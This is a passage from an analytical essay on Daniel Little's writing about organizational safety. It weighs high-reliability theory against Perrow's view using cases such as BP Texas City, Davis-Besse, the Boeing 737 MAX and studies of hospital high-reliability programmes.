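In the same 2018 post, Little also considers letting anyone on a team stop the work. He reports that serious errors in operating theatres fall when any member of a surgical team can stop a procedure, because the team no longer relies on the surgeon's knowledge alone. He makes an exception for nuclear plants, because several of the accidents in James Mahaffey's history of nuclear accidents began when mid-level workers improvised a response to a problem. Little concludes that nuclear workers should keep rigidly to established protocols and that the safety officer's job is to check that they do.

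This exception is hard to reconcile with Three Mile Island, where the operators made matters worse by following their procedures, or with high-reliability research. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Sutcliffe notes that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had 4,303 written procedures, some revised as many as 27 times. She says that no set of procedures can anticipate every situation and that following them blindly is unwise. Aircraft carriers suggest a partial solution. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues point out that junior crew have authority only to stop. That power is much narrower than a power to improvise. It is also safest where stopping removes the danger. A pilot can circle and try again after an aborted landing, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

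### Culture and behaviour

Little's call for a culture of honesty raises the question of how an organization could acquire one. In *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), he reports the view of Andrew Hopkins, an expert on industrial accidents, that companies waste large sums trying to change what workers think and feel about safety. Hopkins considers it more practical to set rules for what people do and monitor whether they comply. He says that campaigns for seat belts had little effect, but drivers began wearing them once they faced fines.

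Enforcing everyday safety rules will not prevent a rare catastrophe, because the events that lead to one seldom appear in daily work. Hopkins wants companies to identify the worst thing that could happen and track its precursors. In air traffic control the worst outcome is a mid-air collision, so controllers' organizations record and investigate cases in which two aircraft come too close. For an oil company drilling a well, the worst outcome is a blowout, and the precursors include failed cement seals and "kicks", when fluid or gas pushes unexpectedly into the well. Hopkins argues that drilling companies could prevent major accidents by giving these events the same attention. In his paper *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he insists that the effort must be "led firmly from the top".

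In an October 2019 post on organizational culture, Little follows the management scholar Edgar Schein in holding that leaders can shape an organization's values, and concludes that they can cultivate a culture that encourages safety. His position differs from Hopkins's, but less than it seems to, because a manager who investigates every precursor and thanks whoever reported it is also teaching people what the organization values. The evidence on culture itself is thin. Little cites a paper by an advisory committee to the US nuclear regulator, which found that experience suggested a link between safety culture and safe performance, but that the available safety statistics could not measure it.

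### Vaughan on air traffic control

Vaughan's later book, *Dead Reckoning* (2021), puts more weight on skill than Hopkins does. She spent long periods with air traffic controllers to find out why their system is so safe. According to Little's 2023 post, *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition*, the book's central finding is that safety depends above all on the controllers themselves. They know the rules, but they have also learned through training and experience to see how traffic is developing and to respond as conditions change. Vaughan calls this shared practical knowledge "ethno-cognition". She also found that controllers and their organizations had kept the system working through many small repairs and adjustments, while the few attempts to redesign it completely had failed.

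Vaughan's history strengthens the high-reliability case by explaining how people acquire the expertise that others are supposed to defer to, which the Berkeley studies only outlined. It also weakens one criticism of those studies. Dulac and colleagues argued that air traffic control was an easy case partly because it had hardly changed in thirty years, but Vaughan describes constant adaptation. Their main objection still stands, which is that the wide gaps between aircraft give controllers time to use their judgement, and equally skilled people might not save a system that allowed them only seconds.

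Little also concludes that reducing staff in control towers makes collisions "incrementally more likely", a point that is not a separate item in his 2019 list. Governments and companies often see spare controllers as waste, or hope that new technology will replace them. Vaughan opposes cutting their numbers, and Little agrees. The reasoning is plausible, but a study of how skilled controllers work does not establish how large the effect is or how many controllers are needed.

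### The conditions applied to Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. Little discusses it in several posts, and it is a good test case because two inquiries examined how BP managed safety. In *Sources of technology failure* (2023), he explains that the instrument measuring the liquid in a tall processing tower worked only up to ten feet, the highest permitted level. Above that there was only an alarm, which workers routinely ignored. The operators did not know that flammable liquid had risen to 80 feet and then to the top. The US Chemical Safety Board's anniversary digest, CSB (2025), describes how the liquid overflowed into a drum, rapidly filled it and shot out of its stack before the explosions. In Leveson's terms, the operators could not enforce the limit on the liquid's level because they could not measure the level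 above that limit.

Several of Little's organizational conditions were missing too. *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019) quotes the board's findings. Late in 2004, BP's refining leadership asked for a 25 per cent budget cut for the following year. The head of the Texas City site argued that this was too deep, given the condition of the plant, and won back less than half of it. The board found that BP's managers had not provided the people and money the refinery needed. They measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding injuries in routine work, but paid too little attention to the dangers of the process itself. The site also lacked a culture of honesty and did not encourage people to report bad news, and managers often failed to investigate incidents properly.

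BP also lacked a suitable safety executive. A panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker reported in January 2007 that the company had many safety staff but no high-ranking leader dedicated to process safety in its refining business. Little's condition of decentralization fits the case less well, because BP was already highly decentralized. The panel criticized the company for giving refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. Hopkins likewise faults BP for the decentralized safety structure it had before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, when safety experts answered to commercial managers, and praises the company for centralizing it afterwards. High-reliability researchers, however, use "decentralization" to mean that the person closest to a danger can act on it. The head of the Texas City refinery had discretion over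 safety but could not get all the money he said the plant needed. Little's condition would be clearer if it distinguished the authority to respond to danger from the responsibility for setting and funding safety standards.

Little also gets the order of the inquiries wrong. He writes that BP commissioned the Baker review after the Chemical Safety Board's report, and that the review largely confirmed the board's findings. According to a statement by Carolyn Merritt, then the board's chairman, the board called for the Baker panel in August 2005, and BP announced the panel's members that October. The board didn't approve its own final report until March 2007, two months after the panel's. The panel was also instructed not to assess responsibility for the explosion. It described the state of BP's five US refineries after the explosion, so its findings support the board's account of the company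 more directly than the board's account of the accident.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, which included Leveson, found weak process-safety leadership at all five refineries, but the 2005 explosion happened only at Texas City. Perrow complained that investigators seldom make this comparison. The missing conditions probably made a disaster more likely at every site, but they did not determine where or when it would occur. The panel's report opens, "Process safety accidents can be prevented." Perrow could accept that about Texas City. He had excluded Bhopal from his system accidents because the mistakes there were avoidable, and the same reasoning would probably exclude Texas City. The case is good evidence that Little's conditions can prevent accidents caused by bad management, but it does not show how well they work against the accidents that Perrow thought no management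 could prevent.

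## Whether the conditions can be recognized and kept up in practice

Little's conditions would be most useful if inspectors could tell which organizations lacked them in time to act. In 2019 Little wrote that organizations could be evaluated on Weick and Sutcliffe's five maxims before a serious failure, and could improve accordingly. He also warned that a company that discourages mid-level managers from raising concerns is in a "pre-catastrophe situation". He did not explain how to evaluate organizations on the maxims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees about 100 power reactors, had already spent years attempting something similar.

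### The search for measurable signs

Little tells this history in *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), drawing on the work of Thomas Wellock, the commission's official historian. The commission's main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of a plant's parts into an estimate of the overall risk. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start more easily than how often a manager ignores bad news. After Three Mile Island, the commission wanted to assess management too, and in 1982 it ordered studies from the Battelle Human Affairs Research Center. But it would use organizational factors only if researchers could measure and validate them and fit them into the risk calculations. Valerie Barnes, a research psychologist on the commission's staff, recalled that her engineering colleagues dismissed her methods as "fluffy".

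In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel urged the commission to give organization and management high priority. The panel acknowledged that research on organizations was less advanced than research on how people interact with equipment. The commission then hired behavioural scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, who identified more than 20 promising factors in five categories: control systems, communications, culture, decision making and personnel systems. They recommended measuring these with surveys, structured interviews, checklists and rating scales tied to examples of behaviour. The assessments were expensive, and plant operators fought them as intrusive. Researchers also found it hard to link the factors to plants' safety performance. The commission dropped the work in the mid-1990s and later adopted an oversight process based on quantitative indicators.

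Serious accidents are too rare to reveal much, so the weak correlations do not show that organization is unimportant. In *Testing the NRC* (2019), Little quotes an estimate by Rose and Sweeting of one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years worldwide. At that rate, 100 reactors would average 0.27 core melts in ten years (1,000/3,704), with a 76 per cent chance of none. Nobody could work out from so few accidents which of 20 factors matter. Researchers have to use lesser events instead, and these may have different causes from catastrophes.

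Little thinks the commission chose the wrong standard. He calls its demand for numbers "thoroughly positivistic" and points out that sociologists have valid methods that do not involve measurement. Investigators can establish a good deal without statistics. They might learn from interviews and documents that a supervisor told staff to drop a concern, or that a company postponed an inspection to save money. Either would be a reason to act, whatever the correlation across plants. Numbers can also be less reliable than they seem. Lochbaum, Lyman and Stranahan, whose book on the Fukushima disaster Little quotes in the 2019 post, report that different computer simulations of the accident gave different results, and that sometimes the same program gave different results when different people ran it.

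Grading organizations is harder than finding faults in one of them. An interview can uncover a weakness, but it can't show how many other plants have had the same weakness for decades without an accident. The inspectors who changed their minds about Union Carbide's West Virginia plant after its leak were also making qualitative judgements. Little can reasonably reject the demand to put culture into a risk model, but if the grades are supposed to predict accidents, someone has to check the predictions. A fair test of his proposal would have assessors grade many plants on the maxims, without knowing their safety records, and then compare the grades with later precursors of serious accidents. The assessors could rely entirely on interviews and observation, but the comparison would be statistical.

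Companies would also have an incentive to prepare for the assessment rather than for an emergency. In *Regulatory thrombosis* (2012), Little reports Perrow's finding that security guards at US nuclear plants received advance notice of the time and nature of simulated attacks, and that half the attacks still succeeded.

### Why organizations let the conditions lapse

An organization that meets the conditions may later stop meeting them. Little offers an explanation in his book *A New Social Ontology of Government*, which he summarizes in a 2020 post of the same name. Large organizations suffer from poor connections between their parts, inconsistent priorities, conflicts of interest and principal-agent problems, in which people who are supposed to act for someone else pursue their own aims. Suppose a refinery manager expects to change jobs in two years. Postponing a repair may improve this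 year's results, and any explosion will probably happen after the manager has left. In a later post on Understanding Society, Little adds that some members manipulate information strategically.

Little went further in *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019), arguing that interested parties perpetually distort what organizations believe and plan, and that organizations are much worse than individuals at carrying out their intentions. High-reliability theorists believe nearly the opposite, that a well-designed organization can be more rational than its members. The two views can be reconciled if safeguards such as an independent safety executive restrain private interests. But those interests also affect the safeguards, since the executives a safety officer might obstruct often control the officer's budget.

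In his 2023 post on Understanding Society about the sources of technology failure, Little divides the causes of disasters into system, organizational, behavioural and regulatory failures. Most disasters involve several. Under system failures, he quotes Hopkins on a study of US refineries, which found that the largest and most complex were also the oldest. Companies had been adding and modifying equipment for longer than any employee could remember. Little infers that nobody, from executives to operators, fully understands such a plant, which limits how much an organization can gain by deferring to expertise. His behavioural examples are more ordinary, such as a tired supervisor who forgets to pass on critical information at the end of a shift.

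The high-reliability features that Little took from Sagan all concern the organization itself, and the main addition to them is the regulatory category. An outside regulator can insist on safety when managers' commitment weakens. But Little lists several weaknesses of regulators: industry influence, too little money, weak enforcement powers, staff who move between agency and industry, and political hostility to regulation.

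### Davis-Besse

Little returns several times to Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. According to the NRC, maintenance workers found a football-sized cavity in the reactor vessel's head on 5 March 2002. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the corrosion to leaks from cracked tubes. No accident followed, but Lyman (2009) judged that the plant had come within months of a core melt that could have been worse than Three Mile Island, partly because its emergency cooling system would probably have malfunctioned.

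The commission's ratings had not indicated the danger. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, notes that on the same day in April 2002, the commission announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top-performing plants and reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

Yet in the autumn of 2001, some of the commission's own inspectors were worried enough about possible corrosion to prepare an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off, in part because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. This counts against the view that better assessment would be enough, since the regulator had the warning and let the plant keep running. It also gives only limited support to Little's case for qualitative assessment,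 because the inspectors were worried about the metal and might not have been able to say in advance that the plant was badly managed.

The commission fined the plant's owner more than $5 million, its largest fine up to then, and the owner agreed to change the plant's safety culture before restarting the plant. Little complains that the commission did not extend its new organizational requirements to other plants, and concludes that the commission cannot take organizational risks seriously. His conclusion is too harsh, because after Davis-Besse the commission also revised its general oversight programme to include qualitative findings from the research it had abandoned, though it still tried to leave management to the companies.

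### The 737 MAX

Little's other main regulatory case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. As he explains in *Regulatory failure and the 737 MAX disasters* (2019), Boeing put larger engines in a new position on an existing aircraft, which changed how it flew. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The pilots had roughly 40 seconds to regain control. The design therefore lacked redundancy where a fault would spread too fast for people to diagnose it.

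In *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), a preliminary account based on public sources, Little blames Boeing for putting cost and speed ahead of its engineers' judgement. He also blames the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Delegation saves public money, draws on the manufacturer's expertise and is meant to free the agency for the most critical checks, but it means that employees judge a product on which their careers depend. In 2011, government auditors had already described one such employee at an unnamed manufacturer, who argued for the company and against the FAA's rules on a fuel system.

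The arrangement also left the agency poorly informed. In *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019), Little cites a *New York Times* investigation that found Boeing made MCAS more aggressive late in development and did not submit the change in a safety assessment. The FAA never fully analysed the system.

Industry lobbyists helped shape a 2018 law that required the FAA to delegate even more. The law could not have caused the crashes, because the FAA had certified the aircraft under the old rules, but it shows how weak the opposition to the industry was. Little concludes that delegation has "gone too far" in aviation. He finds it much harder to say what should replace it, since an agency that took back the work would still need experts, money and the strength to resist the industry.

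Congress changed course in 2020 with a law requiring closer scrutiny. Broderick's *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* reports that approvals of new products now take longer than ever, partly because of that law. If delegation is about a century old, air safety improved enormously while it was in use. The problem may be less delegation itself than a regulator that no longer knows enough to notice when a company has changed something important.

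### Little and Perrow on regulators

Perrow was pessimistic about both regulators and reactors, but for different reasons. In *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), Little observes that Perrow's account of regulation is mainly about power and has little to do with complexity and tight coupling. In one of Perrow's examples, the NRC had toughened its inspections after critical coverage in *Time*. Senator Pete Domenici, who headed the subcommittee that controlled the NRC's budget, commissioned a consultants' study and declared that the agency could manage with $90 million less and 700 fewer employees. The tougher inspections soon ended.

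If the problem is political, better politics might solve it. In 2012 Little read Perrow as criticizing the American system rather than large organizations in general, and said that France and Germany regulate risky industries much better. But his later post on the NRC suggests that the problem is less specific to the United States. It describes Japanese reactor owners who falsified reports, regulators who took jobs with power companies, and an inspector at Fukushima who lost his job after he reported a crack. Other countries may still do better, but Little doesn't compare their accident records.

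Perrow's evidence has a similar gap. In a 2015 article that Little quotes, Perrow writes that almost every recent major industrial accident involved regulatory failure or deregulation. By his own standard for accident investigations, he should also have looked for weakly regulated companies that had no accidents. Little and Perrow both rely heavily on Lochbaum for their view of the NRC, although the inspector general's findings on Davis-Besse independently support that view.

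Little looks for groups that could counter industry's influence. Public opinion is unreliable because attention fades and is often local. Residents of Long Island fought the Shoreham nuclear plant, but people in Chicago and Dallas did not join them. Public interest groups last longer, and journalists can expose failures. In 2019 Little predicted that newspaper coverage of the FAA's role would almost certainly lead to improvements. The 2020 law partly supports his prediction, though two crashes would have put pressure on Congress even without the coverage.

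The American response to Fukushima was less encouraging. Lochbaum and his co-authors describe a proposal to require filters on the vents of certain reactors. The filters would cost about $15 million each and were meant to reduce the chance of contamination costing tens of billions of dollars. After an industry campaign, the commissioners voted 3–2 to delay the requirement and consider alternatives. For example, if contamination would cost $30 billion, a filter would pay for itself by lowering the chance of contamination by one in 2,000 over the plant's remaining life. The industry argued that portable emergency equipment could reduce releases more effectively, so the dispute was partly technical. But people who consider a severe accident almost impossible will find any such expense hard to justify, and Little considers this complacency itself a danger.

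Perrow doubted that even strong regulators would be enough. He wanted to keep large populations away from large quantities of hazardous material, for example by not sending rail tankers of chlorine through cities. This would limit deaths even when companies and regulators both failed. Little reports the proposal sympathetically but focuses more on how regulators could work. Little's 2022 conclusion about the NRC is nearly as gloomy as Perrow's.

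### Evidence from hospitals

Many hospitals have adopted high-reliability practices, so researchers can study whether the practices reduce harm. Hospital errors are common enough to count, but they usually injure one patient at a time, so the results reveal little about the accidents that most worried Perrow. *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2020) found that hospitals adopting the practices had better outcomes, but rated the evidence as low and called for studies with control groups. *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), a US government review, included only two studies. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) used broader criteria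 and found eleven, but did not assess their quality.

The most favourable result in the 2026 review comes from Lyren and colleagues, who followed 32 children's hospitals from 2012 to 2015. Serious safety events fell by 32 per cent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days, and eight of nine common hospital-acquired conditions became less frequent. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements in care could explain some of the decline. Randall and colleagues compared 25 children's hospitals at one point in time and found no clear link between how fully they had adopted high-reliability practices and the amount of serious harm. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), so the data are consistent with either a useful benefit or none. Hospitals with stronger safety cultures had less serious harm, but a good safety record may also lead staff to think well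 of the culture.

In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 US Veterans Health Administration facilities with 121 others. The 18 began training, leadership coaching and site assessments in 2019. Openness about errors improved more at these facilities than at the others, and staff reported more events. Yet recorded adverse events rose slightly at the 18 and fell at the others, and Morales and colleagues report no significant difference in serious events. The comparison was also brief, because the other facilities started their own programmes in 2020 and 2021.

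Recorded harm can rise even when actual harm falls. Suppose a hospital has 100 harmful errors a year and staff report half of them. If a programme cuts the errors to 80 but persuades staff to report three-quarters of them, the recorded number rises from 50 to 60. Researchers therefore need measures that do not depend on staff choosing to report.

A pilot at a single veterans' hospital in Missouri raises the same difficulty. Sculli and colleagues (2022) found in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* that reports of non-serious events there rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients between 2016 and 2018, while potentially serious events fell from 104 to 42. Events that caused death or permanent injury did not change significantly, but one hospital would struggle to detect such a change. At the rates in Lyren's study, a hospital with 100,000 patient-days a year would average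 about eight serious events a year before the programme and five after it, and chance alone often produces a difference of three.

The practices have not clearly made staff safer either. In *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2025) examined injuries from lifting and moving patients at 124 veterans' facilities. A facility's injury rate was not associated with how long it had run the programme or how well established its staff thought the practices were. The facilities may have been too similar for a difference to appear, since the earliest adopters averaged 3.83 on the five-point staff survey and the later ones 3.75. Facilities with more staff per patient had fewer injuries in two of the statistical models, which fits Vaughan's warning about cutting the number of air traffic controllers, but the association disappeared when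 the researchers also accounted for the facilities' size and complexity.
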